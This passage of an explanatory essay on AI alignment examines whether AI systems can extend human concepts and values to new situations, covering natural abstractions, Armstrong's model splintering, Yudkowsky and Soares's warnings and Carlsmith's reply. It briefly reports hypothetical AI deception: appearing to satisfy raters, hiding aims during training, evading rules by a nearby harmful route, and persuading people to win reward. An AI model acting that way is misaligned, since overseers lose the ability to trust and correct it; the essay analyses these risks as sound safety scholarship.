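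They also reported that the newest language models no longer follow the original trend on reasoning tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend continues if the captions are good enough. With detailed captions written by people, a language model's similarity to a vision network correlated at 0.66 with its score on a test of general knowledge, but did not correlate significantly with its score on mathematics problems. A vision network and a language model reached a neighbour score above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks trained on the same kind of data.

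Herbst and colleagues used sets of 1,024 pairs, so their results apply to broad categories and don't address the finding about finer distinctions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) notes that language models differ in how consistently they represent several captions of one scene, and that correcting for this changes which models look most similar to vision networks.

There is fairly good evidence that networks come to share categories like "car" and "tree", roughly as Wentworth's hypothesis predicts. But extending a concept often requires finer distinctions. A mirror-imaged dog is much more like an ordinary dog than like a car, so a network could correctly group it with dogs without representing what is wrong with it.

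### Shared data and shared designs

Networks may also agree because their training data came from the same people. Photographers and writers mostly choose subjects at the scale of everyday human life. A network trained only on data about molecules might form quite different concepts. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often aim for human-like systems, which could lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

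The networks' designs may also contribute to their similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, although an untrained model has learned nothing about the world. These figures come from one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to depend on network size, so they are weak evidence of how much of the similarity comes from design, but they illustrate why a high score alone is poor evidence of shared concepts.

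Networks can also agree on the wrong concept. Two networks trained on pictures of wolves in snow and foxes on grass might both sort the pictures by background, and so agree almost perfectly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the Platonic hypothesis needs a stronger account of what a representation is about. Without one, researchers could mistake spurious correlations for genuine representations.

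For extending human concepts, it doesn't matter much whether a network learned "tree" from forests or from people's descriptions of them. Wentworth accepts that a concept can become natural because people use it. If enough influential people act on a concept, anyone who wants to predict the world needs it. "In copyright" is probably such a concept, since publishers all over the world change what they do when a copyright expires. But when people's behaviour makes a concept natural, the concept gives little guidance in cases that people haven't yet considered.

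### Interests and the menu of concepts

People in the same environment sometimes form very different concepts. Participants in the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island while sailing between two others and track its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought the third island was a refuge for emergencies, although sometimes no such island existed. Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, put to Wentworth the general objection that natural abstractions depend on the observer. Pressure, for example, is useful to someone inflating a tyre, but would be much less useful to a being that cared where each molecule went.

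Wentworth agrees that a learner's interests affect which concepts it uses, but thinks they don't determine which concepts are available. An alien that doesn't care about anything on the Earth's surface will probably have no concept of a tree, just as people who have never met snow may have no concept of snow. But Wentworth expects the available concepts to form a roughly discrete set, with no natural concept that is almost but not quite "tree". Similarly, if a graph has six clusters of points in two rows of three, one method might find all six clusters, another the two rows and another the three columns, but no method would find a continuous range of groupings in between.

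A discrete menu of concepts would make them much easier to teach. If it contained a million concepts, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify one, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Wentworth uses the same idea to explain how people learn words from so few examples. The idea is also a good reply to the argument from grue, because grue-like concepts wouldn't be on the menu.

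The argument is weaker against Miles, because "has a local licence" and "is an experienced pilot" could both have been available concepts at the paragliding event.

The menu may also be less discrete for complicated subjects. A participant in the same discussion compared concepts to ways of compressing a file, where the best method depends on the user's interests only when some information has to be lost. A full summary of a person's health might run to thousands of numbers, and a doctor who can keep track of only ten will choose different ones for an athlete and for a patient in intensive care.

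Another participant cited an old rule in American law that a landowner controlled the space above the land without limit. After the aeroplane was invented, the law changed so that owners couldn't forbid flights overhead. The participant saw this as people revising a concept to suit their values. Wentworth replied that legal definitions are imperfect attempts to capture natural concepts, and that only the definition had changed. This is plausible for a word like "tree", but it is hard to see what natural concept of landownership could have settled how high an owner's rights should reach.

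### From familiar cases to new ones

Some natural concepts extend easily to new discoveries. When people first looked at wood under a microscope and found cells, they still called the things in the forest trees. They had been using the word for whatever those things were, and had now learned more about them.

Other changes break the pattern that made a concept natural, and Wentworth expects that a good theory of abstraction would make such breaks easy to recognise. In the coin example, both halves of the run normally give the same estimate of the bias. If the first half suggests 70% heads and the second suggests 30%, somebody has probably swapped the coin. A stopped heart and permanent unresponsiveness used to occur together as signs of death, until surgeons learned to restart hearts. A system watching for such disagreements could have stopped and asked for help, but it couldn't have worked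 out from the disagreement alone which sign to go by.

Temperature is a harder case for the hypothesis, because a gas at equilibrium is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a system with a natural latent. Every sizeable chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and someone who knows that temperature can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the details of a distant one. But Chua found that procedures that give the same temperature for a body at rest give different temperatures when it moves at close to the speed of light. A concept can therefore meet both conditions almost perfectly in one range of situations and still be extended beyond that range in several reasonable ways.

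### Human values and the things people value

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth estimated a roughly 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. Wentworth later clarified in a comment that the claim he considered highly likely was that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and he raised its probability to at least 85%. He was less sure that "human values" is itself a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ so much between cultures.

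People may share a concept of liberty, for instance, and still disagree about how much safety to give up for it. A system could learn "liberty" and "safety" from the structure of the world, or of human society, without learning how a particular person would trade one for the other. Where extending a concept depends on such a trade-off, Miles's argument still applies.

A system with a good representation of human values might also not act on it. Engineers would have to train it further on data about what people want, such as ratings of its behaviour, and such data are always imperfect. The 2020 essay describes a hopeful case in which the data are good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to learn exactly how people produce the ratings. The system might then use its existing representation of human values as the easiest way to score well. Wentworth warned that there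 might be no data that meet both conditions, and that the system might learn to appear to do what people want.

The essay puts the chance of success by this route at 10% to 20% if there is a simple representation of human values. Multiplying this by the 70% gives 7% to 14%. Wentworth's overall estimate was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. In December 2023, Wentworth cited the 10% figure again and still expected the part about natural abstractions to hold. These estimates are therefore low mainly because of doubt about getting a system to act on the right concepts, with less doubt about whether it would have them.

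## The argument that an adequate extension is enough

Wentworth's hopes depend on human values, or at least the things people care about, being natural concepts that a system can find. Armstrong thinks people's values are unfinished, so nobody can discover how they apply to every new situation. A system might still extend them in a way people would find acceptable.

### Values without a hidden essence

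In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes human values as a collection of pieces. People have preferences about many real and imagined situations, and these often contradict each other when someone tries to extend them or turn them into a system. Armstrong's slides *“Generalised” models* give the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who is both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. While Yugoslavia existed, a person could easily be all three. After it broke up in the early 1990s, that person would have had to decide which loyalties to keep, and their earlier opinions might not have settled the choice.

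Armstrong thinks that human values have no true essence, and that two arguments which assume one therefore fail. The first is that some method must be able to reach the essence in theory, so the only question is whether engineers can find that method. The second, which a sceptic could make, is that a machine that can't reach the essence must fail. No theory shows that extension must succeed or that it must fail, so how hard it is has to be settled mostly by experiment.

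This argument answers the sceptic who demands a perfect extension, but it doesn't show that an adequate one is easy to find. There may be many acceptable extensions but vastly more unacceptable ones. Armstrong agrees that the number of possible extensions is huge and always growing, while the number of useful and acceptable ones is not.

### Votes for women and equality before the law

Armstrong's main evidence that people can extend values without a fixed target comes from the history of equality. The American Declaration of Independence said in 1776 that "all men are created equal". In 1848, campaigners at Seneca Falls, New York, issued a declaration that added "and women" to that sentence. In 1920, an amendment to the Constitution barred states from denying women the vote because of their sex. Armstrong accepts that the result may contradict the original writers' intentions, but he counts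 it as a successful extension because each step followed intelligibly from the ones before.

Another of his examples is equality before the law. People have strong feelings about fairness, but these depend on the situation, and a storyteller can make almost any behaviour seem fair or unfair by changing the story. Legal equality turns some of these feelings into a fairly simple principle, that the same laws apply to everyone. It leaves out others, since two people can be equal before the law and very unequal in wealth. Armstrong doubts that people who started again from the same feelings would necessarily arrive at the same principle. They might instead organise society around a different concept of equality.

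Human rights have also been fairly easy to extend, which Armstrong attributes partly to the clear division between humans and everything else. Some of the fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where the division is less clear. If large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive, people would have to decide whether rights should cover beings who might not value the same things as humans. Armstrong suggests that people could draw the boundary generously or avoid creating such cases, for example by not producing chimpanzees with greatly increased intelligence. A cautious AI system could similarly avoid plans that lead to situations its concepts don't cover.

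These examples show that an extension can turn out well even when nobody knew in advance what the result would be. They are weaker evidence about how often that happens, and Armstrong says there are failures too. People today also judge the history of equality by values they inherited from it, so they are likely to approve of the result. The change from the Declaration to the amendment took 144 years, so people had time to argue about each step. An automated system might not give them that much time.

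### Why having the right candidate is harder than choosing it

Armstrong's method has two stages. The system first generates several candidate extensions, then chooses among them or combines them. Suppose its training pictures show smiling faces with "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces with "sad" written on them. The label could depend on the face or on the word. Later the system comes across unlabelled pictures of smiling faces marked "sad". These pictures show that the face and the word don't always match, but not which one the label was about, so the system should have a candidate for each.

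New pictures can also show which distinctions the system may ignore. If the left and right halves of a smile always occur together, the system doesn't need a separate candidate for each half. Armstrong says this insight came from practical work on image classifiers. Researchers have since tested several ways of generating candidates.

Much of the discussion of Armstrong's work has focused on how to choose among the candidates, but he thinks the bigger challenge is having the right one among them. Most machine learning methods produce a single candidate. Ensemble methods, which train several networks, produce a few. Bayesian methods consider a huge number, but somebody has to assign them probabilities beforehand, which Armstrong calls "a bit of a cheat". If a system's candidates included both making people happy and making videos of happy people, he would consider most of the problem solved.

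This seems right. People's answers can narrow down a list of concepts, but no number of answers can pick out one that isn't on it. The guarantees for cautious learners had the same limitation.

Armstrong also denies that the method depends on asking people to choose. Asking is a "practical stopgap" for current systems and will not work in the end. The vault example shows one reason why, since people can answer reliably only about plans they understand.

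Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, made a related point in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He thought that getting a classifier to ask about ambiguous pictures was worth doing but shallow, because it doesn't show how to make a very capable system pursue any chosen concept. Armstrong replied that the classifiers were a simplified case of a more general aim, which is to update a system's goals whenever its model of the world changes. Gorman added that giving AI a strong understanding of human values was probably harder than making it more capable, but that some of the methods might carry over. Soares's criticism of the classifiers still seems fair, because a system can have the right candidate, and even recognise it as right, without acting on it.

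### Combining candidates cautiously

When a system can't tell which candidate extension of a concept is right, it may be able to partly satisfy several. Armstrong points out that most people have never worked out how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, and that several answers might suit them. Nearly all of those answers lead to a world that contains both art and living people.

Suppose a system gives one candidate a weight of 0.7 and another a weight of 0.3, and has to divide a single resource between them. Let *x* be the share that goes to the first. If the value of each candidate is proportional to its share, the weighted total is

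0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x,

which keeps rising until the first candidate has everything. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would have the same result. Armstrong suggests adding logarithms instead, so the system maximises

0.7 ln x + 0.3 ln(1 − x).

This is highest where 0.7/x = 0.3/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.7. The resource is then split 70 to 30.

| First candidate's share | Weighted sum of values | Weighted sum of logarithms |
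|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | **−0.61** |
| 90% | 0.66 | −0.76 |
| 100% | **0.70** | −∞ |

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the logarithmic method never leaves a candidate with nothing. Its split also doesn't depend on the units the values are in. If the second candidate produced 100 times as much value from the same resource, the linear method would switch to giving it everything, because 0.3 × 100 is more than 0.7. Under the logarithmic method, the split would stay at 70 to 30, because multiplying a value by 100 only adds a constant to its logarithm.

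Armstrong thinks the linear answer is sometimes right. In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), he imagines a robot that can earn one reward by staying on the left or another by staying on the right. If both rewards really are linear, supporters of either would accept a rule that gives everything to the reward likelier to be correct, as long as nobody yet knows which one that is. They would accept it because an even chance of getting everything or nothing is worth as much to them as a guaranteed half. The rule seems alarming because people's values aren't linear. For example, doubling the amount of friendship in the universe would not make up for losing all the fun.

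Using logarithms therefore assumes that, for human values, more of one good thing can't fully replace another. This assumption is plausible, but a system can't get it from the mathematics.

### Where the combination breaks down

Cautious combination doesn't work if one candidate is the exact reverse of the other. With equal weights, any outcome worth *V* to the first is worth −*V* to the second, so the total is

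0.5V − 0.5V = 0

for every outcome, and the system prefers nothing to anything else. Logarithms don't help, because a negative number has no real logarithm. Armstrong accepts this. It is easy to combine a desire for human flourishing with a desire for paperclips, since a system can produce some of both, but very hard to combine it with a desire for extreme suffering. He calls the conservative combination a placeholder and not a finished method.

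*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reply to Armstrong's earlier work, objects more generally that if each candidate is only roughly right, a weighted mixture of them is only roughly right too. The weights determine how much of one candidate's value the system will sacrifice for another's, so they also don't guarantee any candidate a share.

Suppose the right candidate has a weight of 0.3 and two wrong ones have 0.35 each. One plan gives all three a value of 0.6. Another gives the wrong ones 1 each and the right one 0. The weighted totals are 0.6 and 0.7, so the system chooses the second plan and sacrifices everything people wanted. In the discussion of that essay, Armstrong answered that this happens only if the right candidate's value is roughly linear. If losing something important sharply lowers that value, and the system takes this into account, it will avoid the second plan.

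Adding logarithms rules out that plan, but the protection is limited. If the second plan gave the right candidate a value of 0.2 instead of 0, the system would choose it, because its sum of logarithms would be about −0.48, compared with −0.51 for the plan that gives every candidate 0.6. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a value of 0.2 means in practice, such as a dull life or a miserable one.

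A stricter rule would choose the plan whose worst result across the candidates is best. Armstrong argues against this in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). If the world had a trillion trillion features and one was essential, but the system didn't know which, the strict rule would forbid it to risk any of them, however small the chance that a given feature matters. Armstrong prefers to put whatever people know about the trade-offs into a weighted mixture.

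The same essay says that no way of combining candidates can make up for a missing variable. If a system's goals include only world economic output and human survival, no formula of those two quantities will make it take people's happiness into account.

### The preference that flips with the blockchain

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that the world always has some new feature. For example, the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of all Bitcoin transactions, reaches a new record length almost every day. Suppose Filan wants a high balance in his bank account. One extension of this preference is that he will always want a high balance. Another is that he will want a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one from then on. Once it reaches that length, the two extensions are exact opposites, so a cautious combination of them gives no guidance.

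This is Goodman's "grue" applied to preferences. Filan added that some new features matter enormously, such as a change that turned off everybody's consciousness. A system has to ignore the extra block but take the loss of consciousness very seriously, although both are new.

Armstrong gave several answers. A preference that flips is more complex than one that doesn't, though he doesn't want to rely much on complexity. More importantly, no other part of human values behaves like this, so it would be surprising if one did. If Filan's preference were going to flip, there should also be some trace of it in his behaviour, such as a remark about cashing out on a certain date. Finally, people have preferences about their own preferences. Most would say no if asked whether they wanted their values to reverse when the blockchain got longer.

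Armstrong also suggested that odd extensions tend to cancel out. For every candidate on which Filan starts to want the opposite, there is another on which he starts to want the same thing twice as much. Suppose a system gives a weight of 0.8 to the ordinary preference and 0.1 to each of these. The total is

0.8 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.9,

so it still wants a high balance, only slightly less strongly. But this depends on the weights. Filan asked why the ordinary preference and its reverse shouldn't simply average out to zero, as they would if each had a weight of one half. Armstrong compared this to the problem of induction and agreed that the system needs a prior, meaning a set of starting probabilities, that favours the ordinary preference.

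The answer about traces also needs a prior. A preference that flips next year may look exactly like an ordinary one until then, so the lack of a trace is good evidence only if the system knows how people usually behave. Parents, for example, want presents to be wrapped until December 25 and unwrapped from then on, and they say so in advance. If 1% of preferences were going to flip on a given date, and 90% of those left some sign beforehand, a preference with no sign would have only about a 0.1% chance of flipping.

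Among these answers, the appeal to people's preferences about their preferences clearly assumes human values. Armstrong says that one can't infer values from observations without assumptions about how people's statements relate to what they want, which he and Mindermann proved. He also accepts that programmers may build in values without noticing. For example, a programmer who tells a filter that list articles are probably clickbait is using a judgment about what is bad for readers. Armstrong would happily hand-code a rule against values that "randomly reverse for no reason" and then test whether it helped.

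I think the rule against reversals without a reason is a good answer to the blockchain example, because nearly everyone shares this assumption and it is easy to state. It helps less with the features that do matter, because the system still has to recognise what counts as a reason. Knowing that consciousness matters and the length of a blockchain doesn't is a large part of knowing what people value, as Miles argued about other concepts.

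### What strong optimization does to an approximate concept

So far, the new situations have arisen without the system looking for them, but a capable system can also search for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a system much more intelligent than people would find and exploit the situations where its goals differ from human goals.

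One page of the book's online supplement explains how such differences could arise. An AI trained to paint a barn red might end up with a preference for smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a system that could get approving looks or bright colours in other ways.

Another page, *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, argues that extreme cases would be normal for a superintelligence, because it would constantly have options that no person or AI had before. It would also tend to pick extreme options, since the best solution to a problem is often at an extreme. The page quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system will often push any variable its goal doesn't mention to an extreme value. For example, a factory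 planner that maximises output and has no instructions about noise will allow as much noise as the extra output requires.

Searching for good plans is more dangerous than judging plans that people supply. Suppose a system's concept of a good plan is wrong about one plan in a million, and that it gives those bad plans very high scores. If people ask it to rate a thousand ordinary plans, the chance that any of them is one of the bad ones is about 0.1%. If the system searches ten million plans for the highest score, it will find about ten bad ones and probably choose one of them. The concept is equally accurate in both cases. The search would turn out much better if the mistakes were mostly scores that were too low, because the system would then pass over the misjudged plans.

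Some experimental evidence supports this. According to *Goodhart's law*, pursuing an imperfect measure of a goal helps up to a point and then makes things worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports this pattern in a wide range of simulated environments. It also describes a method for stopping early that provably avoids the decline, so an imperfect goal can be safe to pursue up to a point.

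Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the hope that an AI with partly human values would give people at least a share of what they want. According to *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, partly loading human values into a machine is not the same as loading all of them with a low weight. This is a serious problem for cautious combination, because a 30% share for human flourishing is worth having only if the candidate is human flourishing. If it is something that only resembled flourishing in training, the system will devote the 30% to that instead.

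Armstrong largely agrees about the danger, and his 2021 essay quotes the same passage from Russell. But he hopes that a system can add missing variables to its goals as its knowledge and power grow. *But exactly how complex and fragile* gives another reason for hope, that learned concepts may be much closer to human ones than handwritten definitions are. For example, a network trained on photographs would generate far better faces than someone working from a written description. A closer match makes errors smaller and rarer, though a strong enough search could still find them.

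### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to the book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that optimizing the long-term future extremely hard for slightly wrong values would produce a nearly worthless world. But he doesn't think anyone needs to build a system that does this. He thinks people should aim for AI that follows instructions safely and doesn't resist correction (*corrigibility*). Such a system needs to reject certain actions, and he thinks a concept can be good enough for that without being exactly right.

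Carlsmith compares recognising pictures of cats with creating the most cat-like picture possible. An image classifier can be reliable enough for ordinary use even though it doesn't see cats as people do and is vulnerable to adversarial examples. Creating the most cat-like picture requires a much more accurate concept of a cat, because any error in the concept can affect the result.

An AI system might avoid violating "schmonesty", a concept slightly different from honesty that matched it throughout training. If a system that avoids dishonesty is safe because it won't lie to gain power, this one may well be safe too. It only has to classify the dangerous lies correctly, even if it disagrees with people about white lies or strange hypothetical cases. People's own concepts of honesty differ in the same way, and they can often still trust each other. Carlsmith notes that even the most "schmonest"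 action possible probably wouldn't involve taking over the world.

He also says that the book doesn't establish the claim it needs, which is that small differences in the concepts that restrain a system would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power in the situations it will actually face. Showing that the system's motives will produce odd behaviour somewhere is not enough. If having too many functions that fit the training data were enough to cause failure, machine learning would fail on new data far more often than it does.

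This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an approximate concept must lead to disaster. But even if a system uses a concept only to filter its actions, its search for the best plan can still select one that the filter wrongly passed. Suppose the system in the earlier calculation uses its concept only to reject bad plans, and then picks the most profitable plan that passes. About ten bad plans in ten million will get through, and if breaking the rules is profitable, the system may well choose one of them. Carlsmith discusses this as the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor", in which a system that is forbidden to lie finds some other harmful route to the same end. He thinks the problem is most serious for a system with a great many ways to take power, so he puts more hope in systems of intermediate ability, because people can still restrict their options and test them at a fixed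 level of ability before relying on them.

Carlsmith also warns that unfamiliar concepts make a system's behaviour harder to predict, and that a system might behave well in training to hide its aims. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on systems that are smarter than people and have motives strange to us, and he wants researchers to use earlier systems to find a better approach.

His reply supports only part of what Armstrong hopes for. Armstrong wants definitions of concepts such as flourishing that remain at least adequate in whatever strange futures an AI could bring about. But a powerful system that maximises flourishing in those futures would need almost exactly the right values, as Carlsmith agrees. Armstrong's method looks more promising for the narrower task of rejecting dangerous actions, but that task also involves extending concepts. Armstrong describes corrigibility itself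 as extending the idea of a well-intentioned assistant to systems far more capable than any human assistant. Carlsmith warns that if an AI came to understand the world in radically new terms, its old concept of "lying" might no longer apply in the same way.

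## Whether there is a correct extension to find

Carlsmith's warning about "lying" could come true in two ways. The concept might still have a correct application in the AI's new picture of the world, and the AI could get it wrong. Or the concept might have no correct application there until people chose one, so the AI would have nothing to match.

### Waismann's cat

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined checking the statement "There is a cat next door" by looking at the animal, patting it and getting it to purr. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Waismann asked whether to call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, and thought that people's past use of the word "cat" does not determine the answer.

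Waismann called this *open texture*. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. People can make a vague word like "tall" more precise by agreeing on a cutoff, such as 1.835 metres, but they can't remove open texture this way because they don't know in advance what odd cases will arise.

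The word "mother" seemed definite until new technology made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the fetus and a third to raise the child. Armstrong calls this kind of case model splintering. According to Shapiro and Roberts, a community can decide the new cases one way or the other, let the word take on several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Until people do one of these things, a machine that picks one of the three women as *the* mother may be unhelpful, but it hasn't made a factual mistake.

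Many philosophers make an exception for words like "gold". They think such words refer to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples, and that scientists can discover that nature. Waismann imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, so the substance would be gold if its nuclei had 79 protons, whatever radiation it emitted.

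This answer seems good for gold, but it doesn't cover most words in people's instructions. Shapiro and Roberts point out that people classify things for many purposes besides scientific ones. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist has more reason to group them with oranges. Further research into reproduction would not show which of the three women is really the mother.

Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann did not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The difference matters for a machine because more evidence may help if a case has an answer that nobody knows yet, but somebody has to decide if it has none.

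### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who later applied Waismann's term to law, gave the best-known example in 1958. A rule forbids vehicles in a public park. Hart thought the rule clearly covers cars, but that bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are open to debate. Lon Fuller replied with a truck from the Second World War, in perfect working order, that some citizens want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is as clearly a vehicle as any car, but the rule's purpose gives little reason to keep it out. So even a system that identified vehicles perfectly might apply the rule incorrectly.

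Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, asked 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 members of the public to sort up to 25 things into vehicles and non-vehicles. Some relied on their ordinary understanding of the word, and others on a dictionary definition or on samples of how people use it. Judges, students and the public gave very similar answers. Most people in each population classed airplanes as vehicles, but each population was split over canoes, so legal training evidently doesn't reveal whether a canoe is a vehicle.

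An earlier experiment in the same work, with 206 people, comes close to testing how people extend a concept from limited evidence. One group said which of ten things were vehicles. Another group learned the invented word "ailac" from a list of words that often appear near "vehicle", such as "electric" and "motor", and from nine snippets of text in which "ailac" replaced "vehicle". Only about half of the second group thought that a bus was an ailac, and most rejected bicycles, airplanes and golf carts, which most of the first group called vehicles. Nine snippets are very little to learn from, but more text might not have helped. Tobia notes that in some large modern collections of text, "vehicle" never refers to an airplane, although most people think an airplane is a vehicle.

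### How many concepts share a word

People who disagree over canoes could still share the concept and differ only at its edges. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether people share even a concept's central meaning. They assigned each of 1,799 people one animal or American politician. Someone assigned "finch" answered 36 questions, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and then answered them all again. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not guessing.

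The researchers then grouped people with similar answers, using a statistical method that adds a group only when the data justify it. In samples of up to 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 versions of each politician concept.

| | Animals | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Versions found from similarity judgements | 5 to 13 | 9 to 19 |
| Versions found from feature judgements | 6 to 11 | 6 to 16 |
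| Chance that two people share a version | 14% to 70% | 13% to 33% |

The second row comes from another experiment, in which 1,000 other people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?" This experiment used a different method and produced similar numbers, but the same team ran both.

Someone who thinks penguins are more like whales, because they swim, and someone who thinks they are more like chickens, because they are birds, could still point to the same animals at a zoo, so these results don't show that people disagree about which animals are penguins. Marti and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have understood the features differently, for instance by taking "interesting" to mean different things. But people who associate different features with the word "penguin" might well apply it differently in a new case, such as a laboratory-bred penguin that couldn't swim or had no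 feathers.

People were also poor at noticing the variation. When asked how many people out of 100 would agree with their answer, they typically said about two thirds, even when almost nobody else gave that answer. An engineer who labels training examples alone may therefore not realize that colleagues would label them differently.

### Judgements that widen as cases grow rare

One person's concept can also change within an hour. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The judgments of students who saw a steady proportion of blue dots did not shift.

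That first study had only 21 usable participants, but six more studies supported it. The shift still occurred when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to stay consistent. The shift reversed when blue dots became more common. People who judged 800 computer-generated faces began to see milder ones as threatening once threatening faces became rare. People who reviewed 240 research proposals began to reject ambiguous ones once clearly unethical proposals became rare.

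Other researchers have found the same shift. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two successful replications with colours and shows that models of judgement from 1965 and 1984 can predict its size and timing. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* reports a similar but small effect on what people count as mental illness.

Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) review experiments in which people learned after each answer whether they had been right, in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. With this feedback, people became *less* willing to report something as it became rarer. In more realistic tasks, such as spotting road hazards or cancerous blood cells, people without feedback mostly showed no reliable shift in either direction.

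Drift is hardest to correct for the concepts that depend most on human judgement, because feedback requires an independent way to check the answer. A radiologist can learn from a biopsy whether a shadow was a tumour, but a reviewer has no comparable test for whether a borderline proposal was unethical. Suppose a company pays people to flag harmful replies from a chatbot. As the chatbot improves and harmful replies become rare, the reviewers may start to flag milder ones, and a system trained to match them would learn a wider concept of harm that nobody had chosen.

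Levari and colleagues don't claim that every such change is a mistake. A shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start counting jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. Telling these cases apart requires a view about what each concept is for, and observing the drift doesn't provide one.

### Measures that part at the extremes

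Even a person whose judgements never drifted might apply a concept using two measures that usually agree. People did this with temperature before they found that felt warmth and thermometer readings could disagree. "Vehicle" may be another example. Tobia had 82 people rate how far each of ten things was "prototypically" a vehicle and how far it was "technically" one. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. A car is a vehicle by both standards, but an airplane or a canoe is one only in the technical sense.

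The measures are especially likely to disagree about which case is *best*. The table gives invented scores for how much ten people enjoy their lives and how satisfied they are with them overall.

| Life | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | **10** |
| Satisfaction | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | **10** | 9 | 8 |

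The correlation between enjoyment and satisfaction is about 0.92, so someone who wanted only to tell the good lives from the bad could use either measure. But J is the most enjoyable life and H is the most satisfying. A system told to produce the best possible life would have to choose between the measures, although the people who gave the instruction may never have needed to.

Among existing cases, the disagreement grows fairly slowly as the group gets larger. Suppose enjoyment and satisfaction both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. In a group of ten people, the person with the most enjoyment will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for enjoyment and 1.38 above the mean for satisfaction. In a group of a million, the figures are about 4.86 and 4.38. The gap has tripled, but the person with the most enjoyment is still exceptionally satisfied.

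A system that can create new cases is more dangerous. A drug that raised enjoyment but not satisfaction could widen the gap between them as far as the dose allowed. The correlation of 0.9 describes how the measures varied in ordinary lives, when nobody was trying to change one without the other, so it is no guarantee that they would stay correlated if someone did.

### Whose judgement counts

People who want a machine to follow "human intent" may mean different things by it. Suppose a hospital wrote a rule in 1970 to "inform the baby's mother" of any test result, and a surrogate has now given birth to a baby who will live with an adoptive mother.

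One target is the speaker's own judgement, which is the easiest to check if the speaker is available to ask. But the staff who wrote the rule had probably never considered surrogacy, and a person who answers on the spot may be careless or misinformed, like the owner of the mirror-imaged dog, who would have called it healthy.

Courts often favor the general public's understanding of the words. Tobia quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote of statutes in 1899 that "we do not inquire what the legislature meant". Tobia lists reasons for this preference, including that it helps people know what to expect and may keep judges from imposing their own beliefs. These are also good reasons for a system that serves the public to do the same, though a personal assistant should probably give more weight to what its user meant. But for surrogacy, as for canoes, there may be no general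 understanding to follow.

A second target is what the community later decides. Armstrong's history of equality fits this well, since the suffragists' extension eventually became law. But nobody can check a prediction of that decision until the community makes it, and countries may decide differently. The decision could also be the kind of drift Levari and colleagues found. A powerful system might also influence the decision. If engineers rewarded a system for matching what people eventually said about surrogacy, it could earn the reward by persuading people to agree with it.

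The third target is what people would say if they knew more and had thought longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this for AI in 2004, called *coherent extrapolated volition*. In the hospital's case, people who thought about the purpose of the rule might say that a result about an inherited disease should go to the woman who supplied the egg, and that a result about feeding should go to the woman raising the baby. Unlike the first target, this one allows for people's ignorance and haste, but no one can observe it directly.

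### Whether reflection has one destination

Critics of Yudkowsky's proposal object that reflection may not lead to a single set of conclusions. Someone's mood on first hearing an argument might affect whether they accept it, and that could affect which later arguments persuade them.

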